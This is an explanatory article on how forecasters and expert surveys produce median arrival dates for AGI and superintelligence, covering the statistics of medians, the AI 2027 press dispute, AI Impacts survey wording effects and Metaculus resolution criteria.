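# Median arrival dates for superintelligent AI: how forecasters produce them and how question definitions change them

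## What a median arrival date states

A median arrival date is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a stated event will have happened. Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence mostly reach the public in this form. Researchers answering surveys, users of forecasting websites and builders of quantitative models all produce a year, and headlines tend to give only that year. Superintelligence, roughly AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, is the most demanding event that people forecast this way.

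A forecaster whose median is 2040 thinks superintelligence is as likely to arrive by 2040 as it is to arrive later or never. This is a much weaker claim than "superintelligence will arrive in 2040". The same forecaster may see only about a 3% chance of it arriving in that particular year.

### The curve behind the date

To give a median, a forecaster needs at least a rough cumulative distribution, a curve showing the probability that the event has happened by each date. For example, a hypothetical forecaster, B, gives 20% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 75% by 2060 and 90% by 2100. The curve can never fall, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2060. The probability that the event happens within a period is the difference between the curve's values at the start and end of that period, so B gives 25% to the years from 2040 to 2060. The quartiles are the dates at which the curve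 passes 25% and 75%. Joining B's answers with straight lines puts the lower quartile at about 2032 and the upper one at 2060. Half of B's probability therefore lies in a span of 28 years, and the width of that span can't be worked out from the median alone.

Two forecasters can look much further apart when only their medians are compared than when their full probability distributions are. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between the researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. They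 agree that this is not a huge difference. Some of the thirteen-year gap between their dates may exist because superintelligence and full automation are not quite the same event. Still, a reader could not infer Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 from his 2040 median alone.

Converting a single probability into a median requires guessing the shape of the probability curve. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, reconstructs its members' past views. In 2018 Kokotajlo put 30% on human-machine parity by 2040, which the group converts into a median of "maybe" 2070. In early 2020 he gave 40% by 2040 for a similar event, high-level machine intelligence, which the group converts into "maybe" about 2050. The second probability is ten points higher, and the estimated median is twenty years earlier. Where a cumulative probability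 curve is nearly flat, a small change in its height greatly changes the date at which it reaches 50%.

### Why mode, median and mean come apart

Forecasts of this kind usually have a long tail of late dates, because the event cannot arrive before today but could arrive in fifty years or two hundred. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gives another reason in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He argues that the money, chips and researchers going into AI are growing at rates that cannot last, so if the milestone does not come soon, those inputs will grow more slowly and each later year will bring less progress. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog describes the result as uncertainty that "gets smeared out over more years in the right tail".

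With a long late tail, three common summaries of one forecast give three different answers:

- The mode is the single most likely value; for dates, people usually mean the modal year.
- The median has half the probability on each side, however far away the late half lies.
- The mean weighs every outcome by its distance, so a few very late outcomes can drag it far out.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One step toward this is reducing the cost and increasing the speed. Lifland gave that step a median of 6.9 months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% interval from 1 to 48 months. The step's duration is lognormal in the model, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the median is the geometric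 mean of the two bounds, √(1 × 48) ≈ 6.9.

A lognormal distribution with median m and spread σ has a mode of m·e^(−σ²) and a mean of m·e^(σ²/2). Lifland's interval implies a σ of about 1.51. With a median of seven months, the most likely duration is about 0.7 months, or three weeks, and the mean is nearly 22 months. Any of these three figures could be an honest answer to "how long will this take?"

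The finished forecasts are also skewed toward later dates. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to after 2050, so the interval extends four years before the median and more than twenty years after it. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, working with one of the two models, reached a median of 2032. Yet 2027 was among the most likely single years in every model-based version. A forecaster can consider 2027 one of the most likely years and still think the event will probably come later, because no single year in a wide distribution holds much probability.

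Forecasters cannot compute a mean from an interval whose upper end is given only as ">2050", but they can still find the median, because they need to know only that those outcomes are late. This is a large part of the median's appeal for forecasts that extend further into the future than anyone feels able to describe.

### Probability on "never"

Some forecasters think the event might never happen. Their curve levels off below 100%, which moves the median later. Suppose B's curve is conditional on the event eventually happening, and B then adds a probability p that it never does. The chance by any date is multiplied by 1 − p, so the new median is the date when the original curve reaches 0.5/(1 − p).

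| Probability on "never" | Height the original curve must reach | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 2040 |
| 10% | 55.6% | about 2044 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 2050 |
| One third | 75% | 2060 |
| 40% | 83.3% | about 2082 |
| 50% or more | 100% or more | none |

The steps grow because B's curve flattens. When the probability of "never" reaches 50%, B has no median date, even though B may still think the next fifteen years dangerous or exciting. The mode stays where it was, since scaling down a distribution does not move its peak. The mean has no finite value if "never" gets any probability, however small, so people who report a mean date have to set those cases aside first.

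A forecaster who stops at 2100 often leaves open whether the remaining probability means "later" or "never". This makes no difference to the median if the curve has already passed 50%, but it matters a great deal for conditional questions. By Lifland's own account in the AI Futures Project history, his views in 2021 roughly matched those of the analyst Holden Karnofsky on transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, so his median was about 2060. Assuming that the event happens by 2100 raises every probability up to that date by half, which moves the median to where the original curve reached 33%. Straight-line interpolation puts that point near 2050, about ten years earlier, even though the underlying forecast is the same.

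A median also depends on assumptions about the world. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. A reader who thinks any of these events is likely should have a later median than they published.

### Combining forecasters who disagree

When several people forecast the same event, someone has to combine their curves into one date. The example now includes two more invented forecasters alongside B. A thinks the event is close, and C doubts that it will come this century.

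| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 85% | 95% | 99% | before 2030 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 2040 |
| C | 1% | 3% | 8% | 20% | after 2100, if ever |
| Average of the three | 27% | 46% | 59.3% | 69.7% | about 2046 |

One method takes each forecaster's median date and then finds the middle of those dates, which is 2040. C's median doesn't need an exact date, as long as it is the latest. Another method takes the middle probability at each date and finds when it reaches 50%, which is also 2040. With an odd number of forecasters, the two methods always agree, because the middle probability reaches 50% exactly when more than half of the forecasters' median dates have been reached.

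The other method averages the probabilities at each date and takes as the median the date when the average reaches 50%. The average is 46% in 2040 and 59.3% in 2060, so linear interpolation puts the median at about 2046.

The mean of the three medians cannot be calculated, because nobody can write down a median for C. Substituting a date for C does not help much, because the result depends on the date chosen. With A rounded to 2030, the mean is about 2057 if C is entered as 2100 and 2090 if C is entered as 2200.

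Neither of the two workable methods is clearly better, and they measure somewhat different things. The median of medians is the middle forecaster's date, however extreme the others are. Averaging gives the forecast that someone who trusted all three forecasters equally should hold, so each forecaster's confidence affects the result. If A became certain of arrival by 2030, the averaged median would move from 2046 to 2039. If C instead gave arrival a zero probability at every date, it would move to about 2049. The median of medians would stay at 2040 in both cases, which protects it against a careless or attention-seeking answer but also discards whatever A and C know.

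Averaging also keeps the disagreement visible in the spread. B's upper quartile is 2060, whereas the averaged curve is still below 75% in 2100. The two methods' medians, 2040 and 2046, are only six years apart, so a reader given only the medians would miss this larger difference.

### Which event the date is for

The same arithmetic applies to a football result, but superintelligence is harder to define. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Yudkowsky, *Superintelligent*, 2016). AISafety.info's guide to the vocabulary quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

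Good's and Bostrom's definitions are close, but they differ in ways that could matter for a date. Good's requires the machine to far surpass the cleverest individual in every intellectual activity, while Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. Neither definition quantifies "far" or "greatly" or specifies a test. Yudkowsky tries to make the idea more precise with a scale of performance that runs from subhuman through par-human and weakly superhuman to strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) and optimal. A superintelligence must reach one of the top two grades in every cognitive domain. The "optimal" grade covers cases such as noughts and crosses, where humans can already play perfectly and a machine cannot do better. Someone would still have to decide what margin is significant.

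Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, though people disagree about where it lies. According to AISafety.info, the term refers to AI that is competent across about as wide a range of domains as a human. Most people who use the term also require at least human-level ability, but some have applied it to Gato, a single model that could do many tasks, but not all of them well. Superintelligence is by far the highest bar in that guide, but AI might reach it soon after the others if an intelligence explosion follows.

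Most published dates are for AGI or something near it. AGI is the earlier step, and "human-level" at least suggests a test, which is to compare the AI's performance with people's. The AI Futures Project's longest record of past forecasts is of AGI medians, though its members consider the passage from AGI to vastly superhuman AI at least as important to forecast, "despite getting far less attention". Forecasters therefore often infer a superintelligence date by taking an AGI date and adding the time they assume the remaining progress will take.

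Even people who follow the subject closely use the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" inconsistently. On AXRP, Lifland recalled that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median for AGI "or maybe superintelligence", then added that the superintelligence median might have been 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that timelines now typically measure the time until some form of superintelligence. He counts AI that can fully automate AI research as superintelligence, but the AI Futures Project treats it as an earlier milestone. He says people may also use a timeline to refer to effects in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, or visible AI takeover.

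### The newspapers and the AI 2027 dates

A dispute in January 2026 involved most of these distinctions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained on his blog the same day that the year in the title was not quite the team's forecast, although it could easily be read as one. According to his post, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept the scenario at 2027 because that was still his modal prediction and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as something like an 80th-percentile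 fast case.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released at the end of 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had. The Guardian and others then reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his timeline. In TechCentral.ie's version, the forecast for autonomous coding moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and superintelligence was forecast for 2034. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's article, mentions that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that other team members had expected later dates, but its comparison of the old and new dates ignores this.

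In its correction, the AI Futures Project lists three errors in news articles. First, some articles implied that the group had been confident of a 2027 arrival, which it says it never was. Second, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal prediction with the new model's output at median parameters, and the Post also compared the old prediction with Kokotajlo's new medians. Third, the same four papers attributed the default forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's parameters and the site labelled it accordingly.

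"Output at median parameters" is the result of running a model once with every uncertain input set to its median. A true median comes from running the model many times with inputs drawn from their whole ranges, and the two can differ considerably. If development has two consecutive stages, each equally likely to take one, two or six years, the median of each stage is two years, so the run at median inputs gives a total of four years. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is seven.

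Comparing the same person's medians for the same event shows a smaller shift than the headlines did. Kokotajlo's AGI median was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. If a bare year stands for its midpoint, as the group assumes in its graph, his median moved by about two and a half years. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, or three and a half years. A reader who compared the scenario's early 2028 date for superintelligence with the newspapers' 2034 would have found a shift of six years.

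The coding forecasts differ more from the press account. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was already 2030 when the scenario appeared, so much of the reported move from 2027 to the early 2030s never happened in his case. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts Kokotajlo's median for the new model's coding milestone at late 2029, earlier than the date the press gave for him. The new milestone is somewhat easier to meet than the superhuman coder, so the comparison is imperfect.

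The newspapers were right that both men's forecasts had moved later. The group also concedes that the mistake was easy to make, since it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. In the comments under the GreaterWrong copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one author wrote that they had contacted every publication involved. One publication replied and denied any error in its article.

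The group revised its medians again in April 2026, moving them earlier than the January dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that fully automated AI research would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone substantially and deliberately slowed development.

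## How expert surveys ask for a date

Kokotajlo and Lifland are professional AI forecasters, and each takes his median from a full probability curve. Researchers who answer a survey usually give only three numbers, and the people running the survey fit a curve to those numbers. The longest-running series of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sent it to researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences.

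Its best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) define in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter version of the definition in an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, which required machines only to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They are also told to consider whether machines could do the work, even if nobody would use them for it, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. HLMI is still a lower bar than superintelligence, since the machines don't have to outperform human workers by any particular margin.

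### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts asks for the date in two ways. Under "fixed probabilities", respondents give the number of years until they would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%. Under "fixed years", they give the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The last figure should have been 50, as in the other questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 40 got into an earlier survey by mistake and they kept it so the waves would stay comparable. Either way, each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability.

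AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution, which is often used for waiting times, to the three pairs. Its cumulative curve starts at zero and approaches 100% with a long late tail. Two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine the curve, and AI Impacts chooses the values that minimize the squared differences from the respondent's answers. With only two numbers to adjust for three answers, the curve usually passes near the answers rather than through them.

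Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 9% chance within 10 years, 26% within 20 and 59% within 40. A gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 20 years matches all three almost perfectly:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/20) · e^(−t/20)

This curve reaches 50% after about 34 years, 90% after about 78 and 96% after 100. The fit interpolates the median between two of the respondent's answers, but it extrapolates the 90% date, because the respondent gave no estimates beyond the fortieth year.

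A gamma curve also gives no probability to HLMI never arriving. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, who ran a similar survey in 2019, point out in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that some respondents may think HLMI will never come, and they advise caution about the far end of the fitted curves. In the 2023 wave, some people typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years and found that the exact figure made no difference.

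AI Impacts averages respondents' individual curves at each date and publishes the date when the average reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues also call this averaged curve the "mixture" distribution. It can differ considerably from a typical answer, as in their 2016 results for the automation of all occupations. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years gave median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The averaged curve reached 10% after only 20 years and 50% after 122. Some of the difference may arise because the curve also includes people who answered the fixed-years version, but averaging also lets a minority with very early dates make the 10% date earlier.

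Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of respondents' shape parameters and, separately, the median of their scale parameters, and drew one curve from the two. They had planned to average, but switched because they had seen evidence that the median method gives better forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. It produces a steeper curve but hardly changes the 50% date. The two methods give nearly the same date for the 2019 data, and for the 2016 data the switch moves the HLMI date from 2061 to 2058. Data cleaning can have an effect of similar size, so a difference of a year or two between surveys means very little. AI Impacts, for example, first reported 2059 for its 2022 wave, then 2060 after small changes to its code.

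### Two versions of the same question

One version of the question gives a probability and asks for the year, and the other gives a year and asks for the probability. Someone with consistent views who names 2050 as the year of a 50% chance should answer "50%" when asked about 2050. Any one person may be inconsistent, but two large groups chosen at random should hold about the same mix of views, so their average curves of probability over time should nearly match. Some difference could come from fitting the curves, because the two versions sample different points. Apart from that, Grace and colleagues consider the versions logically equivalent.

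People give earlier dates under fixed probabilities than under fixed years. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that the wording affected answers to all their prediction questions, and also found an effect in their pilot studies. For HLMI, they regressed the logarithm of each respondent's median number of years on the question wording, controlling for region, seniority, gender and citations. The coefficient for fixed probabilities was −0.34, only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Since e^(−0.34) is about 0.71, respondents given fixed probabilities expected a wait about 29% shorter than those given fixed years.

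Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect in 2019 and described the timelines under fixed probabilities as "57% shorter". They seem to have read their regression coefficient, −0.570, directly as a percentage. The outcome is again a logarithm, so the coefficient has to be converted. Since e^(−0.570) is about 0.57, the timelines were 57% *as long*, or about 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues also ask anyone citing these regressions to mention that none of the significant results would survive a correction for testing many variables at once.

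The 2023 wave is a better test because it is much larger. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to each version and kept each person on the same version throughout. The HLMI forecasts combine answers from 1,714 people. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years (2040) under fixed probabilities and after 34 years (2057) under fixed years. The published median of 2047 gives both versions equal weight. If AI Impacts had used only one version, it would have reported a date seven years earlier or ten years later.

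This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast, from 2060 in the 2022 wave to 2047 in the 2023 wave. The wording can't explain that shift, because both waves combined the two versions of the question. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined forecast of 2022.

Wording can also affect whether people appear to have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the 2016 respondents again and could match 49 of them across the two surveys. The combined date for HLMI in this group had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. When the researchers separated the two versions of the question, they found a significant change among people who answered the fixed-years version (p = 0.03) and no significant change among the others (p = 0.86). The groups are so small that I would not rely much on this result.

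Nobody has established why people answer this way. Respondents may base their answers on the numbers in the question. Someone with no firm view might give middling probabilities when asked about 10, 20 and 40 years, but modest round numbers of years when asked about probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The two sets of answers need not fit the same probability curve.

It is also unclear which version is more accurate. Grace and colleagues found that earlier forecasting research had documented the same kind of difference but gave no clear guidance, so they averaged the two. They still did not know which to prefer after the 2023 wave. Shorter-range predictions could in principle show which is more accurate, since some have already come true. By January 2022, two of the milestones in the 2016 survey had happened, while respondents' forecasts had implied 3.9 (95% interval 1 to 7). Two events are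 far too few to compare the versions, and accuracy on milestones might not carry over to HLMI dates. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between respondents' milestone dates and their dates for HLMI.

### The same test on subjective experience

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used both versions of the question in a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. It asked when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels from its own point of view. The fixed-date version used the time of the survey, 2034 and 2100.

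The raw answers resemble the earlier results. Researchers who received fixed dates gave a median chance of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in about 2071. Researchers who received fixed probabilities gave median dates of 2050 for a 50% chance and 2100 for a 90% chance, whereas the other group gave only a 70% chance by 2100.

However, when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the resulting medians, they found no significant difference between the versions (p = .882). With about 1,400 people in the two samples, a twofold difference like the one in 2023 would probably have shown up.

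The lack of a "never" option under fixed probabilities may explain part of the raw pattern. Dreksler and colleagues suspect that it made those forecasts earlier and less reliable. In a separate question, researchers gave an average chance of 29% that AI will never have subjective experience. Anyone who puts more than 10% on "never" has no date for a 90% chance, so any year they enter contradicts their own beliefs. The fixed dates also extended to 2100, whereas the HLMI question stops at 40 years, so the fitted curves required less extrapolation, which could be why the medians agreed. Still, AI having subjective experience is so unlike HLMI that this one result is weak evidence against the effect found in three surveys about what machines can do.

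### Every task or every occupation

The choice of event affects the answers much more than whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. Instead of HLMI, AI Impacts asks some respondents about "full automation of labour", which is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions give the same instructions about juries and feasibility.

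AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the wave of December 2024, which came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports its medians. Together with the earlier waves, they give this series:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
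| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist largely of tasks. Full automation should therefore be feasible by the time HLMI arrives, or very soon after. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, so they should have given full automation roughly the same chance by then. But the averaged curve for full automation reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116, which puts it far below 50% in 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 15% for 2047, and the true figure is probably a little higher because such curves tend to rise faster early on.

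Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. One is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, so people answering the other question may have allowed for wars or other disasters. This could make their dates later, but to lower a 50% chance by 2047 to 15 or 20%, they would need to think such a disruption more likely than not.

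Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date. This seems plausible, but researchers can't isolate the effect in the 2023 data because everyone who gave a date for full automation answered the questions in the same order.

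Forecasts for tasks and occupations differ even when the question is about a single job. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median of 30 years for HLMI, but 109 years for automating the work of an AI researcher. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. Machines that do every task better than human workers would also do AI research better, so automating AI research should not take longer than reaching HLMI. The forecasts for individual tasks are much more consistent with the HLMI forecast. The hardest mathematical task in the 2016 survey, routinely proving publishable theorems, had a median of 43 years, just under the 45 for HLMI. Perhaps respondents think of judgement, responsibility and odd cases when asked about an occupation, but not when asked about "every task", which logically includes them.

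Grace and colleagues also wonder whether people include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Their other results give this limited support. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, well before 2047, let alone 2116. When they named the occupations likely to be automated last, they most often chose ones in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77).

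A preference for human workers could delay automation long after machines became capable of it. Respondents were asked to disregard this, but some may have answered about adoption anyway. That would explain why respondents named healthcare (56), management (49) or arts, entertainment, sports and media (39), where customers or colleagues might insist on a person. It is a weaker explanation for the two largest groups of respondents.

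Some answers were also careless. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 participants gave cumulative probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible. Others entered a calendar year where the form required a number of years. Grace and colleagues removed or corrected these answers, and surely missed some less obvious mistakes. But carelessness should affect both questions, and it is hard to see why it would produce later dates for full automation in all four waves.

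Mistakes can shift the later date more, however, because the averaged curve for full automation is so flat. The 2023 median, 2116, is also 93 years after the survey, but respondents who answered in fixed years gave no probabilities beyond 50 years. For them, the part of the curve where the median falls comes entirely from the fitted gamma distribution. The 2116 date is therefore much less reliable than 2047, whatever the reason for the gap between them.

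A change of definition does not always have such an effect. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about an easier version of HLMI, which had to do only more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their median date was 2060. Combined the same way, the 2016 respondents' answers had given 2058 for HLMI that could do every task. The easier event should come sooner, so although the 2019 respondents were different people answering three years later, the comparison suggests that researchers do not adjust their dates very closely to the definition they are given.

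### How the dates moved between 2016 and 2024

The median date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, and another five by December 2024. The median date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 are a change in the forecast.

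Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Grace and colleagues found the change in full automation statistically significant (p = .0052) among respondents who answered in fixed probabilities. The earlier rise from 2138 to 2164 is based on 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so changes in the full automation date between surveys deserve less attention than its distance from the HLMI date.

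The 2023 wave also surveyed a broader population, adding authors from three more conferences and a journal to the NeurIPS and ICML authors who alone were surveyed in the first two waves. This probably did not cause the earlier dates, because Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors who responded held very similar views to the other respondents.

People who choose to answer might still differ from those who don't. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That makes bias on the measured characteristics less likely, but people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more willing to take part.

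For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals it sampled. The results came out 21 months after the researchers answered, so the median of 2042 reflects what they expected at the end of 2024.

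## What the Metaculus questions count as general AI

The researchers in these surveys worked from a definition of a sentence or two, and their dates did not follow it very closely. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events, each question has resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened. Questions 3479 and 5121 each define general AI by four tests. Forecasters must predict when a single system will pass all four of a question's tests, whatever they personally mean by general AI.

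Metaculus renamed question 3479 from *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) but kept the same tests. An old forecast for "AGI" and a newer one for "weakly general AI" can therefore be about the same event. In the older version, Metaculus explained that it used tests because AGI is hard to define precisely and established benchmarks offer something definite to check. It considered this arguably a lower bar than the one in another of its questions, on human-machine parity.

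### The four tests of question 3479

According to the rules, a typical college-educated person could easily pass each of the four tests. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of them as passed. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited a different OpenAI model with each pass. The count was his own judgement, not a ruling by Metaculus.

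The first criterion is a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and try to tell it apart from a human. The system must reliably pass one "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, and a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, describes the format of its 2018 finals. There were four rounds, with four judges, four chatbots and four humans. In each round, a judge questioned one bot and one human by instant message for 25 minutes. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver.

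Passing as human takes more than fluent conversation, because a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. The bot must also hide abilities that people lack. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the lesser bronze prize in 2018, gave the example of being asked for the population of Norway. An exact figure would give the bot away, while "no idea" would sound human.

People disagree about whether any model has passed such a test. Mollick thought GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent one. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a continuing disagreement over whether language models have passed the Turing test at all. Metaculus administrators have read the Loebner criterion fairly strictly, as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because old transcripts show judges giving the chatbots the sort of puzzle used in the second criterion.

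These puzzles are Winograd schemas, sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two things and only ordinary knowledge settles which. In "The sofa wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the sofa. If "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" means the door. A system must score at least 90% on a robust set of these questions, on which people also score at least 90%. The test is meant to measure common sense, although a model that has seen the answers in its training data could pass without having any. Mollick credited GPT-3 with passing it. Even if that was premature, far more capable models have followed, and few people now treat this criterion as an obstacle.

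The third criterion requires the system to match the 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, working only from images of the pages. Mollick thought GPT-4 had reached this standard. However, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can hardly check this, since AI companies seldom disclose their training data, and a model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more than ten. A blog guide to the criteria, *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, leaves the limit out. Without it, the third test is probably as easy for current models as the second.

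The last test is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must learn the game and explore all 24 rooms using only the picture on the screen and the standard controls, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. Points are rare, so a system that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. The test measures exploration and learning from limited experience. Mollick considered it the only test not yet passed.

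Later results suggest that current models have much of the necessary skill. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard software. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 99.9% and, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players.

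The same model has also finished *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in a hobbyist's experiment described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The game paused while the model was thinking, and the model received the character's position as well as screenshots. Providing the position in *Montezuma's Revenge* would break the rule about visual inputs. The pauses might be acceptable, since the rule seems to limit hours of play and not hours of thought, but "real-time" is ambiguous. Neither result is a substitute for a proper attempt at the Atari test, though such an attempt now looks feasible.

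### The harder tests of question 5121

Metaculus question 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, replaces all four tests. Its rules, which a Manifold prediction market of the same name reproduces in full, require that at least some humans could complete the tests, so the standard is no longer what a typical graduate finds easy.

The Turing test now lasts two hours, and participants can send text, images and audio files. The judges are told to ask difficult questions, favour the human participants and unmask the machine. But the system no longer has to pass "reliably", and one success is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.

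Mollick's claim about GPT-4.5 concerned a much weaker test than this. In late 2025, the median forecast on a related Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was still May 2029. That question also requires at least two hours of conversation, and every judge and human participant must have expert knowledge of how AI systems fail. Its pass mark is more forgiving, requiring at least half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

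The second test is robotic, and again one demonstration is enough. Given suitable actuators and instructions written for people, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. To do this, it has to turn written steps and diagrams into a long sequence of precise movements and notice when a part has not gone in properly.

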